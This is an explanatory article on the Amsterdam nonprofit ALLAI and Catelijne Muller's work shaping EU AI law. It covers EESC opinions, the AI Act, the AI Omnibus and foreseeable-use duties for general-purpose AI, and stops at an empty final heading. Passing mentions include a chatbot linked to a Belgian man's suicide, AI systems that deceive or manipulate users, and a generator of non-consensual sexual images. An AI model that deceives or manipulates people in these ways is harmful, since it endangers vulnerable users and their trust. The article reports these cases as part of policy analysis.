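# ALLAI and Catelijne Muller: advocacy for responsible AI in European law

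## What ALLAI is and what it means by responsible AI

ALLAI is a small nonprofit organisation in Amsterdam that promotes what it calls responsible artificial intelligence. It advises lawmakers, mostly in Brussels and The Hague, and teaches companies and public bodies how to apply the rules those lawmakers write. Its founders are Catelijne Muller, its president; Virginia Dignum, a professor of ethical and social AI; and Aimee van Wynsberghe, a professor of the ethics of robotics and AI. They were the three Dutch members of the expert group the European Commission set up in 2018 to advise it on AI. Muller practised law for more than 14 years, according to the OECD's *Catelijne Muller*.

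ALLAI was launched on 11 October 2018 as ALLAI Nederland, the Dutch Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, and its founders hoped to open chapters in every European country. ALLAI's own launch notice, Muller's *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI*, gives the date as "Thursday October 10th", but 10 October was a Wednesday in 2018 and a Thursday in 2019. The error is in the day, because two other sources place the launch in 2018. Muller (2018), *Why entire society should be involved in AI*, posted on the conference's blog on 5 October 2018, announced the launch for Thursday 11 October, and ALLAI's news archive has a report of the launch from 13 October 2018.

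### The bodies Muller works through

Much of whatever influence ALLAI has comes from positions its founders hold elsewhere. Muller's oldest such position is on the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body whose members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other interest groups. EU lawmakers consult the committee on draft laws but need not follow its advice, and it can also write opinions without being asked. One member, called the rapporteur, drafts each opinion. Muller, who sat with the Workers' Group, has been the committee's rapporteur on AI since its first opinion on the subject, and in 2021 she wrote its opinion on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

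The High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission asked it first for ethics guidelines and then for policy recommendations. ALLAI describes its founders as co-rapporteurs of the guidelines.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with more members. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence had the task of negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as van der Hoeven reported in *Inaugural meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. ALLAI is an observer on the committee, so it can follow the talks and comment, but states decide. Muller has since helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for AI models and, in 2026, gained a seat on the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

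### The 2017 opinion

Muller's first large text on AI, an EESC opinion on AI and society, is older than ALLAI. The EESC adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal (EESC, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017). The committee asked for a code of ethics for the development and use of AI, and for a system of standards for testing whether an AI system is safe, transparent and explainable. It wanted Europe to build its own AI infrastructure, with open-source learning environments, real-life test sites and good public data, and to consider a European certificate and label. It also supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons.

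Much of the text concerns work. The committee thought AI was more likely to take over parts of jobs than whole ones, and it worried about software that monitors workers or assigns their tasks without a manager involved. It proposed designing systems that complement people and involving workers in the design.

The contested point before the vote was whether robots should have legal personality, as Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) noted that day. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to explore a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, which would make the robot itself liable for damage it causes. The committee opposed any such status. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch text that its internal market section had approved on 4 May, contains the argument in full. Liability law compensates victims, and it also helps prevent damage because makers who expect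 to pay for it take care to avoid it. Makers would lose that reason to take care if the robot were liable instead. People could also abuse the status by shifting liability to a machine.

Supporters of electronic personhood could point out that the law already treats companies as persons and limits what their owners can lose. The committee answered that behind a company there is always a natural person who is ultimately liable. This is the weakest step in its argument, since limited liability exists so that shareholders do not pay a company's debts, but the point about incentives does not depend on it. More than 150 experts shared Muller's opposition in an open letter that called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical" (Euronews, 2018), and the committee repeated its own opposition in later opinions.

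The committee called the discussion about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, important but complained that it was overshadowing the debate about AI already in use. It also asked policymakers, industry and scientists to watch together for "gamechangers", including striking jumps in AI's abilities that might signal the coming of general AI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can do.

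### Human-in-command

Since the opinion, Muller has kept repeating its phrase "human-in-command". In short, it means that machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks they hand over to it.

Ordinary human oversight begins once an organisation has chosen to use AI. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop", who can intervene in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system run and steps in when something goes wrong. Muller's principle also covers the earlier choice of whether people want AI to make a medical decision, provide care or do a certain job.

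The principle does not settle who makes that choice. Muller says "we", which could mean a patient, a hospital board, a works council or a parliament, and these will often disagree. It is also broad enough for opponents to share. When the EESC later took up AI at work, its Employers' Group filed a counter-opinion, which failed by 136 votes to 112 with 11 abstentions. The employers argued that fully enforcing existing EU law would ensure that humans stay in command, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*.

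In *Advocating Responsible AI Policies Worldwide*, ALLAI calls its own president's 2017 opinion "what is widely considered the 'inception report on AI' in Europe", and credits it with starting the European debate, the EU's AI strategy and the expert group. The claim about the debate is too strong, since the opinion was partly a reply to a proposal Parliament had already made. The other claims are possible. The Commission did set up its expert group the following year, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did so because of Muller.

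### The Ethics Guidelines and the missing red lines

The expert group published a draft of its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments, by the count in Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Ethische Grundsätze für vertrauenswürdige KI* (2019), and released the final version on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust. The group left the first to existing law and spelled out the other two in seven requirements:

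1. human agency: people keep their autonomy and oversee the system
2. robustness: the system is technically sound, secure and safe
3. privacy: it protects personal data, and its developers manage data properly
4. transparency: people can find out how it reaches its results
5. fairness: it does not discriminate, and it works for a diverse public
6. well-being: it does good to society and the environment
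7. accountability: someone answers for what it does

The first of the seven requirements includes human-in-command as one of several forms of oversight. In 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a questionnaire that organisations can use to examine their own systems against these requirements.

ALLAI's definition of responsible AI is nearly the same as the one in the Guidelines. In *Working together for responsible AI*, ALLAI asks for AI that is lawful, "ethically aligned" and "socio-technically robust", the last of which covers safety, explainability, fairness and inclusion. It mainly adds an emphasis on human-in-command. Any weakness in the Guidelines is therefore also a weakness in ALLAI's standard, and one of the people who wrote the Guidelines thought they had a serious weakness.

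Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, gave his account to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up red lines, uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After holding workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refers instead to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

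Of the 52 members, four were experts in ethics and 23 came from companies, or 26 by Klöver and Fanta's count if lobby associations are included. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the result "strongly industry-dominated". He also accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent binding law. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, agreed about the industry's influence and said the head of the trade association Digitaleurope had helped drive the deletion. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so this account comes only from the side that lost the negotiation, though two members give it and anyone can check the final wording. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, Metzinger called the document a compromise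 he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

Klöver and Fanta do not report where ALLAI's founders stood on the red lines, but they describe Dignum's part in a second dispute, over a section on long-term risks such as systems that develop consciousness or become too intelligent to control. Metzinger thought such outcomes very unlikely but worth including. Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote, adding that many members consider these risks unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta quote no explanation from Dignum. Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). In this case the pressure came from academics, including a founder of ALLAI, whereas Muller's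 2017 opinion had kept superintelligence on its list of concerns.

### From guidelines to a charter for insurers

The Guidelines are not binding, so ALLAI helps organisations translate them into their own rules. Its best-documented case is the Dutch insurance industry. The Dutch Association of Insurers, which represents more than 95 percent of insurers in the country, hired ALLAI to draft an ethical charter. After designing a method that took account of existing insurance codes and laws, ALLAI discussed possible norms with insurers, policymakers and civil organisations and wrote the text. The association's members then adopted it as binding self-regulation from 1 January 2021.

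The result, the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Ethical framework for data-driven applications by insurers* (2021), turns the seven requirements into 30 standards. Under human agency, insurers must, where necessary, tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot. Under transparency, customers can always turn to a human and ask for an explanation of the outcome. The fairness standard comes close to a red line, since insurers will not use an application if they cannot rule out unjustified discrimination. Customers can take complaints to the Dutch financial complaints tribunal, a separate foundation audits compliance, and the association can punish insurers that break the rules.

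That is much firmer than the Guidelines. Many of the standards are still soft ("adequate" data quality, "appropriate" security), and the Dutch Association of Insurers concedes in guidance for its members, *Toelichting Ethisch Kader 2025* (2025), that the framework contains no directly testable requirements. The AI Act puts stricter rules on AI that sets prices or assesses risks for life and health insurance, but not on non-life insurance and, it seems, not on fraud detection. The association gives this as a reason for having the framework, telling members that the sector must show it can create responsible frameworks itself if it wants to avoid stricter rules in those areas.

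Muller does not treat the charter as a substitute for law. In *Catelijne Muller on AI and the Ethical Framework*, an interview in the Dutch Association of Insurers' magazine, she was asked whether it was right to class insurance as high-risk. She replied that insurers would only have to meet certain requirements, which she did not find "so strange".

### Who pays for ALLAI

ALLAI started with a grant from SIDN Fund, whose theme for 2018 was responsible AI. The founders spent it on the launch, a website, a first event and an advisory panel, according to SIDN's *ALLAI makes responsible artificial intelligence the norm*. By 2019 they were offering organisations a three-part programme: teaching staff about AI, mapping and assessing the AI already in use, and then writing a strategy.

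Training is still a large part of what ALLAI offers. It has given masterclasses to the Dutch tax authorities, two Dutch ministries, the consumer and market authority, the banking and insurance associations and a Swedish trade union confederation. It also has a compliance programme for the AI Act, which helps clients work out whether a system counts as high-risk and what duties follow. ALLAI both advises on the rules and sells training in them, and it uses its advisory work to advertise the training. It tells prospective clients that because it was close to the making of the AI Act, "you will learn from the best".

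EU-funded research projects are another source. The best known is AEQUITAS. Muller told the European Science-Media Hub in *Raising awareness of the societal impact of AI* (2023) that ALLAI joined it in November 2022. The project's partners are building an environment where developers can test an AI system for unfair outcomes and repair them. They are also studying what the public understands by fairness in AI. Other projects deal with teaching trustworthy AI at universities, predicting cardiovascular disease, and training digital ethics officers for public administrations.

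ALLAI joined the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, on 20 October 2020. It declared five people doing the work of three full-time staff, and no financial data. *Stichting ALLAI Nederland*, a page on LobbyFacts, which republishes the register, showed the entry as lapsed since 13 May 2022 when the page was archived in September 2025. ALLAI's project descriptions give no amounts either, so the balance between grants and training fees is unclear.

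### The AI Act in outline

ALLAI has spent most of its effort on Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, it came into force in August 2024, and an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, changed and delayed parts of it in July 2026. The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are those that form part of certain regulated products or are used in listed fields such as hiring and policing. The Act allows them, but their providers (the firms that develop them) must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, also have duties. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are talking to a machine.

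The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, so three items on Metzinger's deleted list became binding law in some form. The fourth, autonomous weapons, did not, because the Act excludes military AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many other products. Parliament and the member states added these rules during the negotiations, with extra duties for the most capable models.

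## What ALLAI asked of the AI Act and what the law says

On 22 September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) adopted Muller's opinion on it by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee welcomed the proposal's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights but asked for changes to most parts of it (*KI-Verordnung*, 2021, German edition).

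### The 2021 opinion

The committee's broadest worry was the high-risk category itself. It doubted that the requirements on providers would always prevent harm, particularly to rights such as the presumption of innocence, fair working conditions and the right to strike. It also thought a list of permitted high-risk uses could make disputed practices look normal. One example was software that monitors students for cheating during online exams, which the committee considered highly invasive and poorly supported by science.

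The Commission had proposed to ban public authorities from social scoring, meaning the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or character. The European Economic and Social Committee wanted the ban to cover private and semi-public bodies too, because scoring could otherwise spread through workplaces and many other areas. Banks and insurers routinely evaluate people, so a ban this wide needs a limit. In the committee's press release *AI in Europe*, Muller limited it to cases where the information used "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate". A lender could then look at an applicant's debts but probably not at their social life. If a lender showed that social life does predict repayment, the information would be relevant, and the ban would apply only if using it was disproportionate.

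The committee wanted much tighter limits on biometric recognition than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's proposal restricted only live identification by police in public places, so shops, stadiums and employers could still use the same technology, and police could still identify people from recordings. The committee asked for a ban on recognising people by face, gait or voice in public and private spaces, except to authenticate them, for instance at the door of a secure area. It also wanted to ban AI that infers people's emotions, apart from a few uses such as patient care, because it saw no sound science behind such systems. The EU's two data protection bodies had called for a general ban on biometric recognition in public spaces three months earlier, and the committee largely followed them.

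A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. The Commission proposed to let many providers do this check themselves. The committee feared that self-assessment would become a box-ticking exercise and asked for an independent assessor for every high-risk system. The proposal also lacked a complaint and redress procedure for people and organisations harmed by AI, and the committee asked for one.

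Following the human-in-command principle, the committee also wanted the Act to reserve certain decisions for people in fields such as justice, policing, health care, housing, work and education, where decisions have a moral side and serious consequences. It thought the proposal assumed that AI could largely take over human decisions once it met the requirements. It wanted workers who oversee an AI system to be protected so that they could overrule it without fear of demotion or dismissal.

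### The "AIA in-depth" papers

ALLAI made many of the same points in its own name. Muller and Dignum's *Draft AI Act* offered lawmakers replacement wording for parts of the proposal. ALLAI's series of papers *AIA in-depth* ("AIA" is its abbreviation for the Act) then went through the text piece by piece. Muller was involved in both the committee's opinion and ALLAI's papers, so they do not count as two independent views.

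In the series, ALLAI asks for a stronger statement of purpose, inspired by laws on potentially harmful products such as REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. The opening article of REACH, reproduced in REACHonline's *TITLE-I*, makes manufacturers, importers and downstream users responsible for ensuring that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm health or the environment. It also invokes the precautionary principle, which allows lawmakers to act on a plausible danger before the science is settled. The Commission's proposal for AI opened with a list of its contents and had no comparable duty.

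Such a duty would matter most where a system was missing from the high-risk list, because the company would still have to make sure that the system did no harm. The analogy with chemicals is imperfect. A chemical's toxicity is largely a property of the substance, while the harm an AI system does depends heavily on who uses it and on whom, so a general duty would be harder to test. Article 1 as adopted states a purpose, which includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights as well as support for innovation, but it puts no general duty on companies.

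ALLAI also wanted a wider ban on manipulation. The Commission had proposed to ban "subliminal" techniques, which work below the threshold of awareness, and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, but only where they caused physical or psychological harm. ALLAI thought this would cover very few cases. The reasoning in the committee's opinion is that manipulation can change how people vote without injuring anyone, and that AI is often used to choose the targets rather than to deliver a hidden message.

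In *AIA topics General Purpose AI*, Muller (2023) called for a ban on AI practices "aimed at, or resulting in" deception, material distortion of behaviour or exploitation of a person's vulnerabilities. She argued that transparency rules alone could not deal with cases like that of a Belgian man who took his own life after a long conversation with a chatbot, or a companion app whose users became distressed when the company made it less intimate. She conceded that enforcement would be difficult but expected a clear ban to deter companies.

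That wording is very broad. It doesn't require harm, so a chatbot that confidently gave someone a wrong train time could arguably fall under it. The 2021 opinion was more carefully worded, since it required actual or likely harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Muller's 2023 brief also proposed that the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 should bind all AI systems, whatever their risk. She gave the proposal one sentence and emphasized cybersecurity, probably because an attacker can exploit even a harmless-looking system, for instance to get into a company's data. The case for requiring accuracy is weaker, because a wrong film recommendation does little harm. But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level, which could be low for such a system.

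### What the lawmakers adopted

The table compares five requests with the Act as Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

| What Muller or ALLAI asked | What the Act provides | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring by private bodies too | Article 5(1)(c) bans it whoever does it | Little; the score must lead to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context |
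| Ban harmful manipulation generally | Article 5(1)(a) adds manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones | The harm must be significant and fall on a person or group; harm to democracy alone is not enough |
| Ban nearly all biometric and emotion recognition | Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, sorting people by certain sensitive traits, and live police identification in public, each with exceptions | Many other uses remain legal, mostly as high-risk |
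| Independent assessment of all high-risk systems | Article 43 lets most providers in the listed fields assess themselves | Outside checks mainly cover regulated products and some biometric systems |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity duties for all AI systems | Article 15 covers high-risk systems | No general duty in the Act |

The manipulation ban is wider than the Commission's draft and includes Muller's idea that the effect of a practice can matter as well as its aim, but it is still hard to apply. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a practice is banned only if it meets every condition of a prohibition. In a case like the Belgian one, the harm would be beyond dispute, but an authority would also have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that this technique impaired the man's ability to make an informed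 decision.

The committee got part of what it asked for on complaints. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises the market, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. ALLAI had also asked for a right to an explanation. The Act itself gives victims no compensation. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, still lists accessible redress and mandatory third-party audits among the things the Act needs.

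The clearest gap between the Act and human-in-command is that the Act does not reserve a list of decisions for people. ALLAI had wanted to ban AI from making judicial decisions and certain decisions on hiring and dismissal. The Act instead treats AI in these fields as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble states that the final decision in court must remain human, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

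Her proposal on the definition of AI fared better. The Commission had attached a list of techniques that counted as AI. The committee called the list useless and recommended deleting it. The final Act has no such list and defines AI by what a system does. That definition closely follows the OECD's, so the match with Muller's request does not show that she caused the change.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

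ALLAI wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk system, meaning a study of whose rights the system could affect and how. Muller and Dignum objected that the Commission had defined risk in the Act using a fixed, limited set of criteria for judging harm to fundamental rights, although fundamental rights law allows all relevant circumstances to count. An assessment of each system would take those circumstances into account.

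The Commission had proposed no such assessment. Parliament added one for deployers in its 2023 version of the Act. That October, ALLAI published a policy brief on the subject, which it announced in its *AIA topics* a week before negotiators were due to discuss the assessment. The campaign group Avaaz (2023) explained that deployers mattered because the drafts required developers to respect human rights for the intended use of their systems, but placed no matching duty on the organisations that bought and used them. A developer of hiring software, for example, cannot know which applicants a particular employer will reject with it, or whether anyone there will check the results.

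The objections to a broad duty were that it would be burdensome and duplicate existing work. Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* raised the question of whether the rights assessment would be among deployers' heaviest responsibilities. Many deployers already must assess risks to people's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *Zooming in on AI 13*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the rights assessment is wider in theory, since it covers everyone a system affects and every fundamental right. In practice the two assessments largely overlap, because high-risk systems that affect individuals usually process personal data.

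The compromise is Article 27, which binds only certain deployers, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024) points out. Hiring software, for example, is high-risk whoever uses it, but only some users must do the assessment. A city council that ranks applicants with it must, as a public body, and so must a private company that runs public services such as social housing. A supermarket chain does not have to, even if it uses the same software on far more applicants. Private firms that don't provide public services have the duty only if they use AI to score people's credit or to assess risks or set prices in life and health insurance.

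Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk solely because they are part of a regulated product, so it does not require even a public hospital to assess an AI scanner. It also exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

A deployer with this duty must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. It can reuse relevant parts of its GDPR assessment.

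The software's provider must still manage risks to fundamental rights, and the supermarket's applicants can ask for an explanation. But nobody has to study how the software affects applicants at that particular company. The overlap with the GDPR is a poor reason for this gap, because a company that has already done most of the work for its GDPR assessment would have little left to do. The cost argument is stronger for small firms, but lawmakers could have exempted them without exempting large employers.

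### The AI Omnibus and the delay

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules had not begun to apply when the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. They were due to apply in August 2026 for systems in the listed fields and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*, which also reports that Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

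The Commission's main reason was that companies lacked the means to comply. The standards that turn broad duties into technical tests were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the lawmakers conclude that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. Industry had made the same argument. EAIF (2025), which lobbies for European AI companies, said firms would need at least 12 months to implement the standards and asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. The Omnibus delays the rules by 16 months for the listed fields and 12 months for products.

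This is a reasonable case for some delay, but delay also gives companies time to rush products out ahead of the rules. Muller's committee had anticipated this in 2021, when it asked lawmakers to cover systems already in use. The Act instead exempts many existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Wolters Kluwer reported that during the 2023 negotiations Parliament wanted only one year of preparation, because it feared that many high-risk systems would reach the market before the rules applied, while the member states and the private sector wanted two. Systems in the listed fields now have more than three years. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, objected in *The AI Omnibus* that the EU should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and strong enforcement instead of reopening it.

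Some other changes also went against ALLAI's requests. ALLAI had wanted lawmakers to delete a provision that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, still only where strictly necessary.

The Omnibus tightened the law in one area by banning AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or intimate images of people without their consent. The change followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". It therefore takes account of foreseeable uses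 as well as intended ones, as ALLAI had long argued the Act should.

### The fight over Annex I

During the Omnibus talks, ALLAI was most alarmed by a proposal to move the products in section A of the Act's Annex I, a list of product laws, to section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in section A products, which in 2024 included toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. They do not apply directly to AI in section B products, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take them into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products. In its early papers ALLAI had seen no reason to leave out the section B products, and by 2026 it was trying to stop lawmakers from moving the section A products there too.

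Under section A, for example, the maker of software that marks possible tumours on medical scans must meet both medical device law and the AI Act. The outside body that assesses the device must therefore also consider whether the training data suit the patients, whether the system keeps logs and whether a doctor can oversee it. Under section B, medical device law would still require the maker to show that the software is safe and works. The AI Act's own requirements would have no direct force until the EU wrote them into the medical device rules, and it would have no deadline to do so.

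ALLAI's *Open Letter* of 11 March 2026 opposed the move. It lists AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society, the Open Knowledge Foundation, ForHumanity, AI Policy Lab and the testing organisations TÜV and Dekra as fellow signatories. ALLAI warned that separate rules for each kind of product would weaken protection, create legal uncertainty and eventually stifle innovation. The signatories accepted that some simplification made sense, but wanted it to come from guidance on how the Act and product laws fit together. Dignum heads AI Policy Lab, and TÜV and Dekra earn money from testing products, so the coalition is less varied than it looks, though neither fact makes its argument wrong. Groups representing doctors, hospitals and consumers joined a similar appeal in April, the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

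EAIF, on the other side, also had a serious argument that general AI rules on top of product laws would create duplicate paperwork, overload the assessment bodies and cause technical requirements to diverge. Some academics also wanted more sector-specific rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, suggested moving from the approach of section A to that of section B.

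The final text keeps section A but allows exceptions to it. Where a product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission may limit a specific requirement of the AI Act for specific products, provided that this does not reduce the level of protection. For example, if medical device law required equally good risk management, the Commission could limit the AI Act's risk management requirement for tumour software and leave the one on training data in place. This is much closer to what the signatories wanted than a full move to section B, because the AI Act's requirements apply until the Commission finds an equivalent. Under section B, they would have stopped applying directly before anyone had written a replacement. The effect will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

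Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission's original proposal did not do. Machinery law therefore partly governs AI in machines, including robots, which is the sector-specific approach ALLAI had warned against.

The lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI built into a product is high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its failure could endanger people or property and it performs a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not perform a safety function. In 2021, Muller's committee had asked lawmakers to widen the high-risk rules beyond safety components, arguing that AI in a product can also be dangerous in other roles, such as controlling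 a heating system's thermostat.

### Muller's seat on the Advisory Forum

In early June 2026, between the political deal on the Omnibus and Parliament's final vote, the Commission appointed Muller to the AI Act's Advisory Forum. In its press release, ALLAI (2026) quotes her on the Omnibus: "This is the worst time to loosen the reins." ALLAI objected to the timing because language models and AI agents were raising new problems that the Act could handle only if the EU implemented and enforced it well. Muller hoped people from wider society could help return the Act "to the podium it deserves".

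The Forum gives her a limited means of doing so, because it advises the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, but cannot block a decision or punish a company. It has 174 appointed members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. The Forum also has five permanent members, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards organisations.

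The Forum's advice could matter most on technical standards, since these will determine what words like "appropriate" mean in practice. The Forum is also the only formal body under the Act that guarantees civil society an advisory role, as the civil liberties group ECNL stresses in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL also says that key questions remain about how the Forum will work. It held its first meeting on 19 June. In late August, a month after the Omnibus took effect, the announcement of Muller's appointment was still the newest item on ALLAI's news page.

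## The case for holding general-purpose AI to the high-risk rules

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the rules for an AI system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This approach suits software sold to rank job applicants or grade exams. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do both, along with thousands of harmless tasks, and its provider may not intend it for any one of them in particular. Such a model could stay out of the high-risk category even if employers widely used it to reject job applicants.

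Lawmakers were still arguing about whether the high-risk rules should cover general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. One option was to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. That December, the member states chose instead to require general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems, or as parts of them, to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A provider would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith. Parliament was working on separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some academics wanted high-risk duties only for whoever put a general model to a high-risk use.

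### Reasonably foreseeable use

Muller set out her own solution in her brief of 31 March 2023. She repeated it almost word for word that May in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), her written evidence to the German Bundestag's digital committee.

Muller borrowed an idea from product safety law, which expects manufacturers to consider the uses they can reasonably foresee as well as those they intend. A chair maker, for instance, should expect people to stand on the chair. She argued that if a provider could reasonably foresee others using its general-purpose system in a high-risk product or field, the system should count as high-risk, and the provider should have to meet the requirements before selling it. Uses that nobody could have expected would not make a system high-risk.

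Muller thought a separate status for general-purpose AI would invite abuse because the category is hard to define. The member states' definition listed functions such as translation and pattern detection, followed by "and others". Nearly all current AI detects patterns, so the provider of an ordinary system could have claimed the label and any lighter treatment that came with it.

Muller also worried that the industry was relying on ever fewer and larger models. When thousands of products depend on one model, a bias or security flaw in it can spread to all of them. She calls such models "singular points of failure".

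They also lead to what she calls the homogeneity problem. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one employer turns down may get a job at the next. If all employers use the same model, the candidate could fail everywhere for the same bad reason. Shared datasets add to the problem. Muller's example is the data that the news organisation ProPublica compiled on COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Fairness researchers use the data widely, although Mathias Barenstein found a probable processing error that inflated the reoffending rate by more than 24 percent.

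High-risk rules could make a widely used model less biased, but they would do little about homogeneity. A model that meets every requirement can still give every employer that uses it the same wrong answer, and the cost of compliance could leave even fewer models on the market.

Muller expected lighter rules to threaten competition more than the high-risk rules would. If model providers had few duties, the firms that build products on their models would have to do the compliance work, which small firms might find too expensive or technically impossible. Even if the model provider helped them, they would depend on it completely.

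Supporters of separate treatment argued that a general model needs further training for tasks such as detecting tumours, so its provider cannot anticipate every result. Muller answered that the draft already dealt with this by requiring providers to identify gaps in their data and ways to fill them. A provider whose model was trained on few medical scans would have to tell the firm building the tumour software about this gap, and would still be responsible for the quality of the core model.

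### Who can meet which duty

Muller had not seen any overview of which high-risk requirements would be difficult for providers of general-purpose AI, so she went through draft Articles 9 to 15 herself, reading each with foreseeable use in mind.

| Draft article | What it requires | Who could meet it, according to Muller |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous search for risks to health, safety and rights | The model provider, especially for risks that reach other firms' products |
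| 10, data | Relevant and representative data with few errors | The model provider in general; for the people affected by a particular use, only if it can foresee that use |
| 11, documentation | A technical file on the system | The model provider, since firms downstream need the file |
| 12, record-keeping | The technical ability to keep logs | Only the model provider, because others cannot add it later |
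| 13, transparency | Instructions, and output that people can interpret | The model provider, apart from describing the oversight measures that users must take |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system | Mostly the model provider; it could not ensure that two people check each biometric match |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each | The model provider, measured against foreseeable uses |

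Muller concluded that model providers could meet virtually all of the requirements, and that only they could meet some of them. She did not examine whether the requirements were technically achievable, reasoning that a system that cannot meet them breaks the law no matter who is responsible for it.

That is true, but who is responsible determines how much becomes illegal. Suppose no language model can meet the transparency requirement, because nobody can adequately interpret its output. If the duty falls on the maker of a hiring tool, hiring tools based on language models are illegal, but if it falls on the model provider, the model itself is illegal, even for people who only want to translate a recipe. The question Muller left aside therefore matters more for her proposal than for the alternatives.

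### An example: a CV-screening tool

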